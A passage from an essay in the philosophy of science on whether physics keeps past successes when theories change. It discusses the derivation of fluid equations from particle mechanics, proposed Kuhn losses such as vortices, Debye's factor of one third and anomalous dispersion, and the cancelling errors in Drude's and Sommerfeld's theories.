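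Irreversibility is harder to recover. Laudan wrote in 1981 that statistical mechanics had yet to capture it as a genuine limiting case. Perfume spreads through a room and never returns to the bottle, but Newton's laws equally allow its molecules to move in reverse.

In 1872 Boltzmann found an equation for how the positions and velocities of molecules in a thin gas change on average, which implies that entropy never decreases. To derive it, he assumed that two molecules about to collide are statistically independent, so you can't infer anything about one from the speed of the other. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a rigorous route from atoms to the laws of fluids, as part of the sixth problem on his list of unsolved problems.

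The modern version of the problem starts with *N* hard spheres of diameter *ε* in a box of fixed size. A moving sphere sweeps out a tube whose cross-section is proportional to *ε*², so it meets others at a rate proportional to

*α* = *Nε*²

Mathematicians let *N* grow and *ε* shrink while keeping *α* fixed. Collisions then stay equally frequent, but the gas becomes more and more dilute, because the share of the box that the spheres fill is proportional to *Nε*³ = *αε*, which goes to zero.

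Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that Boltzmann's equation follows from Newton's laws in this limit, but only for a very short time. A fluid needs many collisions to settle into its usual behaviour, so his result could not be used to derive the fluid equations. In 2024, Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma extended the result, for spheres in open space, to any length of time over which Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) extends it to a periodic box, in which a sphere that leaves on one side comes back on the other, and combines it with earlier work to derive the equations of fluid motion.

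Kenig (2026) explains in *On particles and waves* that Lanford's method uses a series that stops converging after a short time, so Deng and colleagues divide the whole period into short layers and use a new series in each. But after the first layer the spheres are no longer independent, because some have collided. Deng and colleagues track these departures from independence with diagrams of which spheres have collided with each other.

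The main danger comes from spheres that meet again after an earlier collision has linked them. Each extra meeting multiplies the number of possible diagrams by some power of log(1/*ε*) and their probability by a positive power of *ε*. As *ε* shrinks, the probability falls much faster than the number of diagrams grows, so repeated collisions have a negligible effect on the averages.

The irreversibility depends on how the gas starts. Deng and colleagues assume that the spheres are initially independent, apart from not overlapping. If someone reversed every velocity an hour later, Newton's laws would take the gas back to its starting state and its entropy would fall. This does not contradict the theorem, because the reversed spheres are not independent but arranged exactly as needed to undo their past collisions. The proof therefore recovers the second law as overwhelmingly likely for a gas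 that starts in a typical way, whereas many nineteenth-century physicists believed the law had no exceptions. For dilute gases, this answers most of Laudan's complaint.

### Which fluids the new proof covers

Deng and colleagues get from Boltzmann's equation to the equations of a fluid by letting the collision rate *α* grow as well. They derive the Euler equations, which describe a compressible fluid without viscosity, and the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, which include viscosity and the flow of heat. Averages over the spheres match the solutions of these equations with probability approaching 1, as long as the solutions stay smooth.

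Pulvirenti and Simonella (2026), in *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems*, call this "a landmark result" but stress that the resulting fluid is special, since its pressure is proportional to density times temperature, as in a perfect gas. In water, the pressure also depends on the forces between molecules. To derive the equations for such a fluid, one would let *N* grow like 1/*ε*³, so that the particles stay crowded, and prove that each small region settles into equilibrium. Nobody knows how to prove this from Newton's laws alone. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026) describes the direct limit as "far from being understood". The existing proof also leaves out shock waves and the effects of walls.

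Even for air, the theorem gives no useful estimate of the error. It requires *α* to be much smaller than

√(log log(1/*ε*))

For a cube of air one metre wide, *ε* is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the square root is about 1.8, while *α* is over three million. Deng and colleagues say that this bound seems hard to improve with their methods. Engineers have excellent experimental evidence that the fluid equations work for air, but they could not learn from the theorem alone how well the equations work. Saunders warned about this gap between proving that a limit exists and knowing how close we are to it.

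Newer proofs replace the hard spheres with more realistic particles. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the long-time Boltzmann limit in three dimensions for a class of forces that can include attraction, without a rate of convergence. Deng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, proved it for certain repulsive forces in two or more dimensions, with an explicit rate. Particles that repel one another at a distance can interact three at a time, and a few can collide a great many times in a short period. Deng, Jiang and Wu treat such a cluster as a single object, so they don't have to track every collision in it. Both proofs are still limited to dilute gases, so neither applies to water.

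Fluids also show that Laudan moved too quickly from variables to entities. The theory of fluids describes a continuous substance with a density and a velocity at every point. Particle mechanics can assign values to both by averaging over small regions that contain many molecules, so his first condition is satisfied. But particle mechanics contains no continuous substance. A new theory can therefore assign a value to every old variable without including what the old theory described.

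### Limits compared with refinement

A limiting relation between theories usually involves much more than Gyenis's relation of refinement, which concerns only the distinctions a theory allows. Newtonian mechanics without any laws refines the full theory, but nobody could derive the inverse-square law from the version without laws under any conditions.

Refinement is therefore easier to obtain. A molecular theory can distinguish two bowls of water that differ in temperature or flow even if no one has derived the equations for water, and the 2025 proof did not affect whether particle mechanics refines the theory of gases. Quantum mechanics also assigns different states to a ball at rest and a ball in motion, and physicists can use this difference without agreeing on why each ball has a definite position. So an optimist who relies on refinement can include cases where the limit is unproved or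 incomplete.

On the other hand, a limit guarantees that the new theory keeps the old one's successes only under the conditions in which the limit holds. If physicists in 1850 had successfully distinguished between bodies moving at nearly the speed of light, agreement at low speeds would not have guaranteed that relativity could also distinguish between them. Refinement preserves the old theory's successes wherever it made a distinction, including any successes that were due to luck.

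Where its conditions hold, though, a limit lets physicists work out how far to trust the old theory. For example, the expansion in powers of *β* shows that the Newtonian formula for a spacecraft's kinetic energy is wrong by 1 per cent at about 34,000 kilometres per second, which physicists could not work out from the notion of refinement.

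## Whether physics has lost successes it once had

Physicists cannot always derive an old theory as a limit of a new one. Where they cannot, one has to check the historical record to see whether any successes were lost when the theories changed. Gyenis's optimistic induction needs the historical premise that physicists never gave up a theory that could successfully tell situations apart unless they had another that could also do so. Since the 1960s, historians and philosophers have described cases where physics did lose a success it once had.

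### What a successor can fail to keep

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that almost every new theory has required scientists to give up an older, incompatible one, instead of just adding to what they knew. He thought that the new theory can seldom do everything the old one did. For example, chemists who believed in phlogiston could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. They thought that each metal was a different earth combined with phlogiston, and this shared ingredient gave all metals similar properties. Lavoisier and his followers classed metals as elements, so they could not explain the resemblance by a shared ingredient. Physicists found a new explanation only around 1900, when they proposed that electrons move freely through a metal.

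Philosophers call this a Kuhn loss, but they disagree about what the term covers. Patton, in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, applies it to the discarding of beliefs that used to be standard. Midwinter and Janssen (2012), in *Kuhn Losses Regained*, require the loss of a success, which can be either empirical or theoretical. Heinz Post, who seems to have coined the term, counted only well-confirmed parts of a theory, and he denied that physicists had ever lost one. It helps to separate three things:

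- a lost explanation, when scientists can still describe or predict something but can no longer say why it happens
- a lost prediction, when they can no longer derive a correct result that they used to derive
- an abandoned claim that was never correct, so that giving it up was an improvement

Of these, only lost predictions threaten Gyenis's premise, and only if scientists also lose the ability to tell some situations apart. When chemists gave up phlogiston, they lost an explanation but could still tell iron from iron ore.

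Kuhn argued that if we restrict a theory to the phenomena and the precision for which it already has evidence, then no theory that ever worked can be wrong, including the phlogiston theory. He also argued that scientists could not do research if they trusted their theories only where they had already checked them. These are good objections to the claim that Newton's theory was never really refuted. Gyenis does not make that claim, but his induction has a corresponding limit. It supports only the conclusion that physicists will keep the distinctions they can already make successfully. It gives no assurance that their predictions will succeed in new areas.

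### Why the planets circle in one direction

The planets all orbit the sun in the direction the sun spins, and their orbits lie in nearly the same plane. If each of the six planets known in 1700 had been equally likely to orbit in either direction, the chance of all six going the same way would have been 1 in 32. Followers of Descartes had a simple explanation, which was that a single whirlpool of fine matter carried all the planets round. Newton's laws allow a planet to orbit in either direction, so Newtonians had to treat the shared direction as a fact about how the planets started out. Newton himself attributed it to God.

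Votsis (2011), in *Structural Realism: Continuity and Its Limits*, accepts that the loss of the vortex explanation was a Kuhn loss if it is enough that people once *considered* the explanation successful. He denies that it was a Kuhn loss in Post's sense, because nobody ever detected a vortex and the explanation was never well confirmed. Halley's comet and Neptune's moon Triton orbit in the opposite direction to the planets, and in 2009 astronomers announced a planet, WASP-17b, that orbits against the spin of its star.

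The explanation has also returned in another form. Most astronomers now think that the planets formed in a disc of gas and dust turning around the young sun, so they orbit in the direction the disc turned. Votsis still called this account tentative in 2011, but telescopes have since imaged many such discs around other stars. The account relies on Newton's laws and a history of the solar system, so the Newtonians of 1700 lacked the history but did not need different laws.

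A Cartesian in 1700 could have predicted that the next planets to be discovered would orbit in the same direction as the rest, as Uranus and Neptune do. Newton's laws alone do not imply this, so one could argue that physics lost this small prediction too. But anyone could have made the same guess by generalising from the six known planets, without believing in vortices. Newtonian astronomers could also describe a planet orbiting in either direction and tell the two cases apart, so nothing was lost in Gyenis's sense.

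### The factor of one third

Midwinter and Janssen examined a less familiar case in detail. When a gas is in an electric field, its molecules respond in a way that makes the gas slightly polarised, and its electric susceptibility measures how strongly. Some molecules, such as hydrogen chloride, have one end that is slightly positive and another that is slightly negative. The field tends to line these molecules up, while their thermal motion keeps knocking them out of line. The physicist Peter Debye derived a formula for the result in 1912, adapting one that Paul Langevin had found for magnetism:

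*χ* = *N*(*α* + *Cμ*²/*kT*), with *C* = 1/3

Here *χ* is the susceptibility, *N* is the number of molecules per unit volume, *α* measures how easily the field distorts a molecule, *μ* is the strength of the molecule's permanent charge separation (its dipole moment), *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature.

The one third comes from geometry. In classical physics, *C* is the average of cos²*θ* before the field is switched on, where *θ* is the angle between a molecule and the direction of the field. All directions are then equally likely. The squared cosines of a molecule's angles to three perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each averages 1/3. The result hardly depends on what the molecules are like inside.

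Between 1913 and 1925, physicists used what they now call the old quantum theory, which kept Newtonian orbits but allowed only some of them. It was very successful with spectra, but it gave a different *C*. Wolfgang Pauli calculated a value in 1921 using whole-number quantum rules, and Linus Pauling calculated another in early 1926 using half-numbers. The American physicist John Van Vleck later put the results in a table like this one:

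| Theory | *C* | Dipole moment of hydrogen chloride (10⁻¹⁸ electrostatic units) |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, 1912 | 1/3 | 1.034 |
| Old quantum theory, whole quanta | 1.54 | 0.481 |
| Old quantum theory, half quanta | 4.57 | 0.332 |
| Quantum mechanics, 1926 | 1/3 | 1.034 |

The moment changes because experimenters calculated *μ* from the measured susceptibility, so a larger *C* gave a smaller *μ*. Pauling's *C* also rose with temperature, approaching 4.57. This was odd, since physicists expected quantum effects to fade at high temperatures and the classical result to return.

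To see what went wrong, consider a molecule whose energy of rotation *W* is much larger than its energy in the field, *μE*. In the old quantum theory, its average alignment with the field is

average of cos *θ* = (*μE*/4*W*)(3*m*²/*l*² − 1)

where *l* is its angular momentum and *m* is the part of that along the field, both in units of *ħ*. If molecules rotate about axes in random directions, *m*²/*l*² averages 1/3 and the bracket averages zero. In classical physics, fast molecules therefore contribute nothing. The whole effect comes from a few molecules with so little energy that they swing to and fro instead of turning right round.

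The old quantum theory forbade the state with no rotation, so it left out the molecules that should have produced the effect. It still predicted an effect because its rules favoured some directions over others. With Pauling's half-numbers, for instance, the slowest state has an *l* of 1/2 and an *m* of 1/2 or −1/2. The bracket is 2 for both values of *m*, so the contributions don't cancel.

In quantum mechanics, the square of the angular momentum is *l*(*l* + 1) instead of *l*², and *l* can be zero. The bracket becomes

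3*m*²/*l*(*l* + 1) − 1

For *l* = 1, the possible values of *m* are −1, 0 and 1, which make the bracket ½, −1 and ½. These add up to zero, and the same happens for every larger *l*. Only the molecules with *l* = 0 are left. Each has an average moment along the field of 2*μ*²*IE*/3*ħ*², where *I* measures how hard the molecule is to set spinning, and at high temperatures their share of the gas is *ħ*²/2*IkT*. Multiplying the two gives

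*μ*²*E*/3*kT*

so *C* is 1/3 again. In hydrogen chloride at room temperature, only about one molecule in 20 is in this state.

Four papers reported the recovery in 1926, including one by Pauli himself with Lucy Mensing. Van Vleck then proved that the factor holds for many kinds of molecule and does not depend on the direction used to apply the quantum rules. He later called the old results "wonderful nonsense" and considered their disappearance one of the strongest arguments for quantum mechanics.

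Midwinter and Janssen found that no experiment had favoured 1/3 before 1926, so this is a less clear case of a success lost and regained than it looks. Pauli had proposed a test in 1921. Physicists can calculate the distance between a molecule's two nuclei from its spectrum, and he argued that the molecule's separated charges cannot be farther apart than the nuclei. If the classical moment required a greater distance, it would be wrong. C. T. Zahn tried this test on hydrogen chloride in 1924, but his upper limit was 6 times the classical moment and 13 times Pauli's, so it ruled out neither. Van Vleck's 1932 book on susceptibilities has a chapter on the old theory's failures but does not mention that nobody had evidence of them at the time.

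Midwinter and Janssen therefore describe what was lost as a theoretical feature that later turned out to be correct. Physicists lost little or no ability to tell gases apart. They had no independent value for *μ*, so a wrong *C* gave them a wrong *μ* but did not change the calculated susceptibility at a given temperature. An optimist who tracks measurable distinctions can easily accept this case, but a realist who believed in the classical dipole moments should find it more troubling, since for a few years the best theory of molecules implied that those moments were two or three times too large.

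### A prediction that went missing for nine years

The old quantum theory also had trouble with the way gases bend light, and in this case there was good evidence all along. A gas usually bends light more as the light's frequency rises, but in certain narrow frequency ranges the reverse happens, an effect called anomalous dispersion. Nineteenth-century physicists had explained this by treating electrons as if on springs, and their theories correctly placed the anomalous ranges around the frequencies that the gas absorbs.

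From 1915 Arnold Sommerfeld, Debye and others tried to replace these theories with one based on Bohr's atom. Their theory placed the anomalous ranges around the frequencies at which electrons circle the nucleus. In Bohr's model, these frequencies can be very different from the frequencies an atom absorbs. In a hydrogen atom's lowest state, the electron circles the nucleus about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ times a second, but the lowest frequency the atom absorbs is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ cycles a second. The two kinds of frequency nearly agree only for very large orbits. Paul Epstein concluded in 1922 that the foundations of the new theory must be incorrect, and Bohr had objected even earlier. In 1924 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers found a quantum formula that again placed the anomalous ranges correctly, around the frequencies atoms absorb.

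Dispersion is the best example here of a lost prediction, but whether it refutes the optimist's premise depends on how we state the premise. In his 2022 article, Gyenis compared each theory with the one that replaced it. If the 1915 theory replaced the classical one, the 1915 theory is a counterexample, or very close to one, because it failed to describe measurements that the classical theory described correctly. An optimist can answer that physicists never accepted it as a replacement. This seems historically reasonable given how early Bohr objected, but optimists could use the same answer to avoid every counterexample. To prevent that, we would need a standard for replacement that does not require the new theory to keep all the old successes.

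Dispersion does not refute Gyenis's 2025 premise, which is about everything physicists accept at a given time. A physicist in 1920 could still use the classical formula to describe how a gas bends light near the frequencies it absorbs, so physics as a whole kept an ability that the newer theory lacked.

Physicists in 1930 could do everything with dispersion that physicists in 1910 could, even though one of the theories in between had failed. An optimist could therefore give up the claim that every step preserves past successes, and predict only that physicists will eventually recover any successes they lose. But that prediction needs a deadline, such as the 200 years that Newton-Smith allowed the pessimist. Without one, no loss could refute it, because physicists might always recover the success later.

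### Laudan's alleged losses

Laudan wrote in 1981 that loss occurs "at virtually every level" when theories change, and that later theories sometimes fail to explain even the confirmed predictions of earlier ones. Many of his examples are of lost mechanisms. Copernicus dropped the equant, an off-centre point from which a planet appears to move at a steady rate in Ptolemy's system. Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity did not contain the earlier theory of Jean-Antoine Nollet, even as a limiting case. These examples matter to a realist who thinks the old mechanisms were approximately right, but they do not show that astronomers or electricians lost the ability to predict anything.

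He also named three cases in which, he said, modern physicists had failed to retain all of their predecessors' explanatory successes:

| Laudan's example | What was missing in 1981 | Whether physicists lost a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The irreversibility of heat processes | A full derivation from the motion of particles | No, they still used thermodynamics |
| The mechanics of continuous materials | A derivation from quantum mechanics or relativity | No, they still used it for fluids and solids |
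| The mirror symmetry of physical laws | A theory in which all laws have this symmetry | No, the claim was false |

In the first two cases, physicists lacked a connection between two theories, and they have since found part of it for dilute gases. In the meantime, they kept calculating the efficiency of engines and the flow of water. They abandoned the claim that fluids are continuous, but they still use the Navier–Stokes equations, which leave out the tiny disturbances that molecules cause in the flow (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

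Mirror symmetry is an odd choice. Laudan wrote that physicists had "yet to replicate" the classical thesis that the laws of nature are the same in a mirror, but experiments had already refuted it in 1957. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, so that a magnetic field could line up the spins of its nuclei. When the nuclei spun anticlockwise as seen from above, more electrons came out downwards than upwards. In an upright mirror, these nuclei appear to spin clockwise and still send most of their electrons down, but real cobalt nuclei that spin clockwise send most of theirs up.

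A theory that kept full mirror symmetry would therefore be worse than the present one. Physics has kept the symmetry's real successes, because gravity and electromagnetism still appear to be mirror-symmetric. Physicists can also now use radioactive decay to tell a process from its mirror image.

None of the three cases is a lost prediction. Laudan claimed that some confirmed predictions are lost, but he gave no example in this part of the paper and referred readers to an article he had published in 1976. His claim may still be true, but these cases do little to support it.

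### The Poiseuille equation

Hans Radder proposed a stronger candidate in 1996. The Poiseuille equation says how much liquid flows through a narrow pipe each second:

*Q* = π*r*⁴*P*/8*ηL*

where *r* and *L* are the pipe's radius and length, *P* is the difference in pressure between its ends, and *η* is the liquid's viscosity. Halving the radius cuts the flow to a sixteenth. For example, if water flows through a pipe one metre long and two millimetres wide under a pressure difference of 1,000 pascals, about 0.39 millilitres come out each second, but a pipe half as wide delivers only about 0.025. Doctors use the equation to calculate the flow of blood.

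According to Votsis, Radder argued that nobody can reproduce this equation from quantum-mechanical accounts of fluids. The equation has an excellent empirical record, so this case would meet even Post's strict definition of a Kuhn loss. Votsis replied that physicists never abandoned the equation. It is still in the textbooks, and people still use it to predict and explain. He concluded that we should speak of a loss only when a successful part of a theory is no longer available for use.

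Votsis has a good point, but it conflicts with the structural realists' claim that successful equations survive because later theories contain them, exactly or approximately. He now had to allow that some survive independently of any newer theory. Radder told him that this means giving up convergent realism, the view that successive theories approach a single true account, and Votsis agreed that strictly speaking it does. He also conceded that real losses are possible, and he changed his claim to say that *approximately* all the successful structures survive, which a few isolated losses would not refute.

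Gyenis relies on Votsis's reply and says he knows of no loss that would refute his own premise. In every proposed example he has come across, physicists either lost an explanation without losing any predictions or never discarded the equation. This fits the vortices and the Poiseuille equation. It also fits dispersion if we count the classical formula as part of the physics of 1920.

His not knowing of a case is weaker evidence than it would be after a systematic search, because lost predictions have attracted much less attention than other kinds of loss. Midwinter and Janssen note that most of Kuhn's own examples concern the kind of explanation scientists were willing to accept. For instance, Newton's attraction at a distance looked to many of his contemporaries like a return to the hidden powers they thought they had banished from science. Later philosophers have mostly argued about the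 same sort of example.

### N-rays and the charge of hindsight

An optimist also has to exclude supposed successes that were never real. The French physicist René Blondlot reported N-rays in 1903. He looked for them by watching for tiny changes in the brightness of a faint light in a dark room, and other French scientists reported seeing the changes too. If Blondlot really could tell when the rays were present, physicists lost that ability when they stopped believing in N-rays.

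In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism meant to spread out the N-rays. The observers kept reporting the same results. Gyenis concludes that Blondlot could not tell the situations apart at all, because his apparent ability disappears under ordinary precautions against bias.

Such a test does not depend on any theory of radiation. Suppose that an assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to block the supposed rays, and an observer who has not seen the coin says whether they are present. Someone who is only guessing will be right at least 9 times out of 10 with a probability of

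(10 + 1)/2¹⁰ ≈ 1 per cent

This calculation would be the same if N-rays existed. Wood did his check about a year after Blondlot announced them, so nobody needed a later theory to see that the success was not real.

Gyenis admits that it is anachronistic to demand statistical methods in older cases when scientists developed them only in the past century. He thinks this does no harm, because the methods are independent of any theory's claims about what exists. He is right about the methods, but hindsight can still influence where historians apply them. Someone who believes that N-rays do not exist will look for mistakes in Blondlot's laboratory and may never look for the same mistakes in the work of people who turned out to be right. A genuine success that physicists later lost would be especially easy to dismiss, because nothing in later physics would lead us to expect it.

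Votsis's treatment of vortices shows how easily this can happen. Some of his evidence against them comes from Triton, discovered in 1846, and WASP-17b, discovered more than 150 years later, so it was not available to people choosing between Descartes and Newton. He could have relied on comets alone, because Newton had already objected that they cross the solar system in all directions without being swept along by any vortex. To use the filter fairly, historians should ask whether people at the time could have shown that the supposed success was an error, and they should check surviving theories just as strictly.

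### What a counterexample would look like

A decisive counterexample to Gyenis's premise would be a pair of situations that meets all of these conditions:

- Physicists once used an accepted theory to tell the two situations apart.
- They could do it reliably, even when they did not know in advance which situation they were looking at.
- They later gave up that theory completely, including its equations and rules of thumb.
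- No theory that they accepted afterwards could distinguish the two situations.

N-rays fail the second condition. Dispersion fails the third because the classical formula remained in use, and the vortices fail the fourth because Newtonians could draw every relevant distinction that Cartesians could.

The last condition is very hard to meet. If two situations give different readings on an instrument, any later theory that covers those readings will probably distinguish the situations. To meet the condition, physicists would have to stop having a theory of something they used to measure, which might happen if they came to regard the whole practice of measuring it as a mistake. The best place to look for a counterexample is therefore among careful measurements that physicists stopped making when they gave up the theory that motivated them.

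The boiling of water is an example of what such a search might find. In the early nineteenth century, Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water that boils at 100°C in a metal vessel boils at about 101.2°C in a glass one. Many people who learned at school that water has a fixed boiling point have never heard of this. Physicists can explain the difference by how easily bubbles form on each surface, so it is not a counterexample. Without this explanation, a modern reader of Gay-Lussac's figures might well have attributed the difference to a faulty thermometer.

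## Whether a correct prediction shows a theory was right about its causes

Even if physicists never lose a correct prediction, they may have made some correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Realists infer that a successful theory is approximately true because they think its success would otherwise be a coincidence. Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, replies that success sometimes is a coincidence. His example is the first successful theory of electrons in metals.

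Putnam spoke of a miracle, and the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart had earlier written of a "cosmic coincidence". Pizzochero thinks the difference matters, because calling something a miracle means giving up on explaining it, while a coincidence can have an explanation. In van Fraassen's example, two friends meet by chance in a market. Each can say why he was there, and the two reasons together explain the meeting. We may likewise be able to explain exactly how a false theory came to give a correct answer.

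### Drude's theory of metals

Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz found that the ratio of the two conductivities is about the same in different metals at the same temperature. Ludvig Lorenz later found that the ratio rises in proportion to the absolute temperature *T*. If *κ* is the thermal conductivity and *σ* the electrical conductivity, the Wiedemann–Franz law is

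*κ*/*σT* = *L*

where *L*, the Lorenz number, is typically about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ watt-ohms per square kelvin. It does vary a little. At 0°C it is 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ for sodium and 2.90 × 10⁻⁸ for niobium.

Nobody could explain the law until 1900, when Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a classical gas. He supposed that they fly about freely among heavy, fixed ions, and that each collision with an ion sends an electron off in a new direction. Let *n* be the number of electrons per unit volume, *m* and *e* the mass and charge of each, and *τ* the average time between collisions. An electric field *F* accelerates an electron at *eF*/*m* for a time of about *τ*, which gives it a drift speed of *eFτ*/*m*. Multiplying by the charge per unit volume, *ne*, gives the current, so

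*σ* = *ne*²*τ*/*m*

Electrons also carry heat, because those arriving from the hotter side bring more energy with them. The kinetic theory of gases gives

*κ* = *v*²*τC*/3

where *v*² is the average squared speed and *C* is the electrons' heat capacity, the energy needed to warm those in a unit volume by one degree. Dividing one conductivity by the other removes *τ*, which Drude had no way to calculate:

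*L* = *mv*²*C*/3*ne*²*T*

In a classical gas, *mv*² = 3*kT* and *C* = 3*nk*/2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Therefore

*L* = (3/2)(*k*/*e*)² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

The temperature and everything that could vary from metal to metal have dropped out. This explains why the Lorenz number is nearly constant, although the predicted value is a little under half the measured one. Drude had not used the law to construct his theory, so Pizzochero counts the result as a novel prediction, even though the measurements were decades old.

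Drude himself obtained 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ because he made an error of a factor of two. Pizzochero says the error has no philosophical significance. But it made a rough success look precise, which matters if we want to know how much the success should have impressed a physicist in 1900.

### Two large errors

According to present physics, electrons in metals are nothing like a classical gas. Their wavelengths are longer than the distance between neighbouring atoms, and they scatter off impurities and vibrations of the ions, not off the ions as such. In 1928 Arnold Sommerfeld recalculated the Lorenz number using quantum statistics. No two electrons can be in the same state, so they have to fill higher and higher energies, up to a maximum called the Fermi energy, *ε*. The electrons near this maximum carry the current, and for them

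*mv*² = 2*ε*

They are also almost the only ones that can absorb heat, since an electron far below the maximum would need to move into a state that another electron already occupies. This makes the heat capacity much smaller than in a classical gas:

*C* = (π²/2)(*kT*/*ε*)*nk*

If we put both results into the earlier formula for *L*, the Fermi energy cancels, leaving

*L* = (π²/3)(*k*/*e*)² ≈ 2.44 × 10⁻⁸

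which agrees very well with the typical measured value.

Drude came as close as he did because he made two large errors in opposite directions. His squared speed was too small and his heat capacity too large, each by a factor of about 100 according to Pizzochero. For silver at 0°C, *ε* is about 5.5 electronvolts and *kT* about 0.024, so the factors are about 160 for the squared speed and 70 for the heat capacity. Drude also attributed the temperature dependence to the wrong quantity. In his theory the squared speed rises with temperature and the heat capacity stays constant, whereas in Sommerfeld's the heat capacity rises and the speed stays constant. In both theories their product is proportional to temperature, as the law requires.

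Pizzochero then asks what would happen if someone corrected only one of the errors. For silver at 0°C, the formulas above give:

| Squared speed | Heat capacity | Lorenz number (watt-ohms per square kelvin) |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Classical | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Quantum | Classical | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Classical | Quantum | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Quantum | Quantum | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

Either correction alone makes the prediction far worse. It also makes *L* depend on temperature, so the Wiedemann–Franz law itself would fail.

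Pizzochero concludes that a lucky accident can legitimately explain a theory's success, and that making a false theory truer need not make it more successful. Laudan had suggested in 1981, only as a possibility, that a new theory might describe hidden mechanisms better than its rival but predict less accurately. Pizzochero also thinks that antirealists can combine their explanations. Kyle Stanford had proposed in 2000 that a false theory succeeds when its predictions are close to those of the true theory. This doesn't explain why the predictions are close. In Drude's case, they are close because the errors cancel.

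### What Drude got right

A realist can reply, as Psillos did with his example of the kiwi, that one exception does not refute a claim about what is usually true. Pizzochero finds this reply weak, because realists usually defend their view case by case, and we can learn little about any one theory from a general statement about most theories. The reply also gives no way to recognise other exceptions.

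Drude's success may not have required much of his theory to be right. Pizzochero writes that Drude's value differs from typical measurements by less than 0.00000002 in the usual units, but that margin allows an error of over 80 per cent of the measured value. If the Lorenz number depends only on *k* and *e*, it must be an ordinary number times (*k*/*e*)², because no other combination has the right units. Drude's number was 1.5, Sommerfeld's was about 3.3, and the measurements give about 3.2. So once Drude had assumed that the same electrons carry both charge and heat, and that nothing else affects the ratio, he was likely to get roughly the right size.

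Both errors also come from Drude's use of the classical energy distribution. An electron gas's typical speed and its heat capacity both depend on how energy is distributed among the electrons, so a physicist could not easily have held the half-corrected theories in the table. For example, if the electrons' energies hardly change with temperature, heating the metal cannot give each electron the extra energy that the classical heat capacity requires. Correcting the distribution changes both quantities at once and improves the prediction.

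This also explains why the errors cancel in every metal. Sommerfeld's theory replaces many slow heat carriers with a few fast ones. The share of electrons that can take up heat falls by a factor of roughly *ε*/*kT*, but their squared speed rises by about the same factor. Multiplying the exact factors gives 2π²/9, or about 2.2, for any metal at any temperature. So the cancellation was an accident only in the sense that Drude did not know the reason for it.

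A selective realist could therefore say that Drude was right about the part of his theory that contributed most to his successful prediction, that mobile electrons carry both the charge and the heat. Pizzochero answers that a theory can refer to real things and still be false, just as "Michele Pizzochero is ten metres tall" refers to him but is false. However, this part of Drude's theory also describes what electrons do in a metal, and physicists still accept that description. His success did not support the idea that the electrons form a classical gas, although many physicists took it as evidence for that.

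Physicists could have found the errors in Drude's theory by checking predictions in which those errors do not cancel. With one free electron per atom, Drude's electron gas should add about 12.5 joules per mole to the heat needed to warm a metal by one degree. But the vibrations of the atoms account for about 25, and the measured total for silver is also about 25. His theory also implies that a temperature difference along a wire produces a voltage of *C*/3*ne* per degree, which equals *k*/2*e*, or 43 microvolts. The measured value in most ordinary metals is only a few microvolts. This formula contains the heat capacity *C* but not the squared speed, so the error in the heat capacity does not cancel.

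### Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen

Realists could exclude Drude's success by demanding more accurate predictions. But they would then have to accept Sommerfeld's earlier work on hydrogen, which gave the same formula for the energy levels as Dirac's theory.

Barley, Ruffing and Suslov (2025), in *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective*, go through the derivation. Sommerfeld used the classical orbits that relativity allows and picked out some of them with two rules. The angular momentum had to be a whole number *k* times *ħ*, and a similar rule assigned a whole number *r* to the electron's motion towards and away from the nucleus. Relativity makes the ellipse itself turn slowly, by an amount that depends on *k*. The resulting energies are

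*E* = *mc*² / √(1 + *α*²/(*r* + √(*k*² − *α*²))²)

where *α*, the fine-structure constant, is about 1/137. With *n* = *r* + *k*, this is approximately

*E* ≈ *mc*² [1 − *α*²/2*n*² − (*α*⁴/2*n*⁴)(*n*/*k* − 3/4)]

The term with *α*² gives the levels Bohr had found in 1913, and the term with *α*⁴ splits them. For *n* = 2, *k* can be 1 or 2, and the two levels differ by *mc*²*α*⁴/32, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts. This is about 1/75,000 of the energy needed to free the electron from either level.

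When Charles Galton Darwin and Walter Gordon solved Dirac's equation for hydrogen in 1928, they got the same formula with *j* + ½ in place of *k*. Here *j* is the electron's total angular momentum, including spin. It takes the values ½, 3/2 and so on, so *j* + ½ is always a whole number, as *k* was.

Many physicists have explained the agreement by two errors that cancel. Sommerfeld left out the electron's wave behaviour as well as its spin. If we take account of waves but not spin, *k* becomes *l* + ½, where *l* can be 0, 1, 2 and so on. For *n* = 2, the possible values of *l* are 0 and 1, so the difference in *n*/*k* changes from

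2/1 − 2/2 = 1

to

2/(1/2) − 2/(3/2) = 8/3

As Barley and colleagues point out, the predicted splitting is then 8/3 times too large. Erwin Schrödinger ran into this problem when he tried a relativistic wave equation in 1925, and he never published the attempt. Correcting one error would therefore have made Sommerfeld's prediction worse, and the same is true of Drude's.

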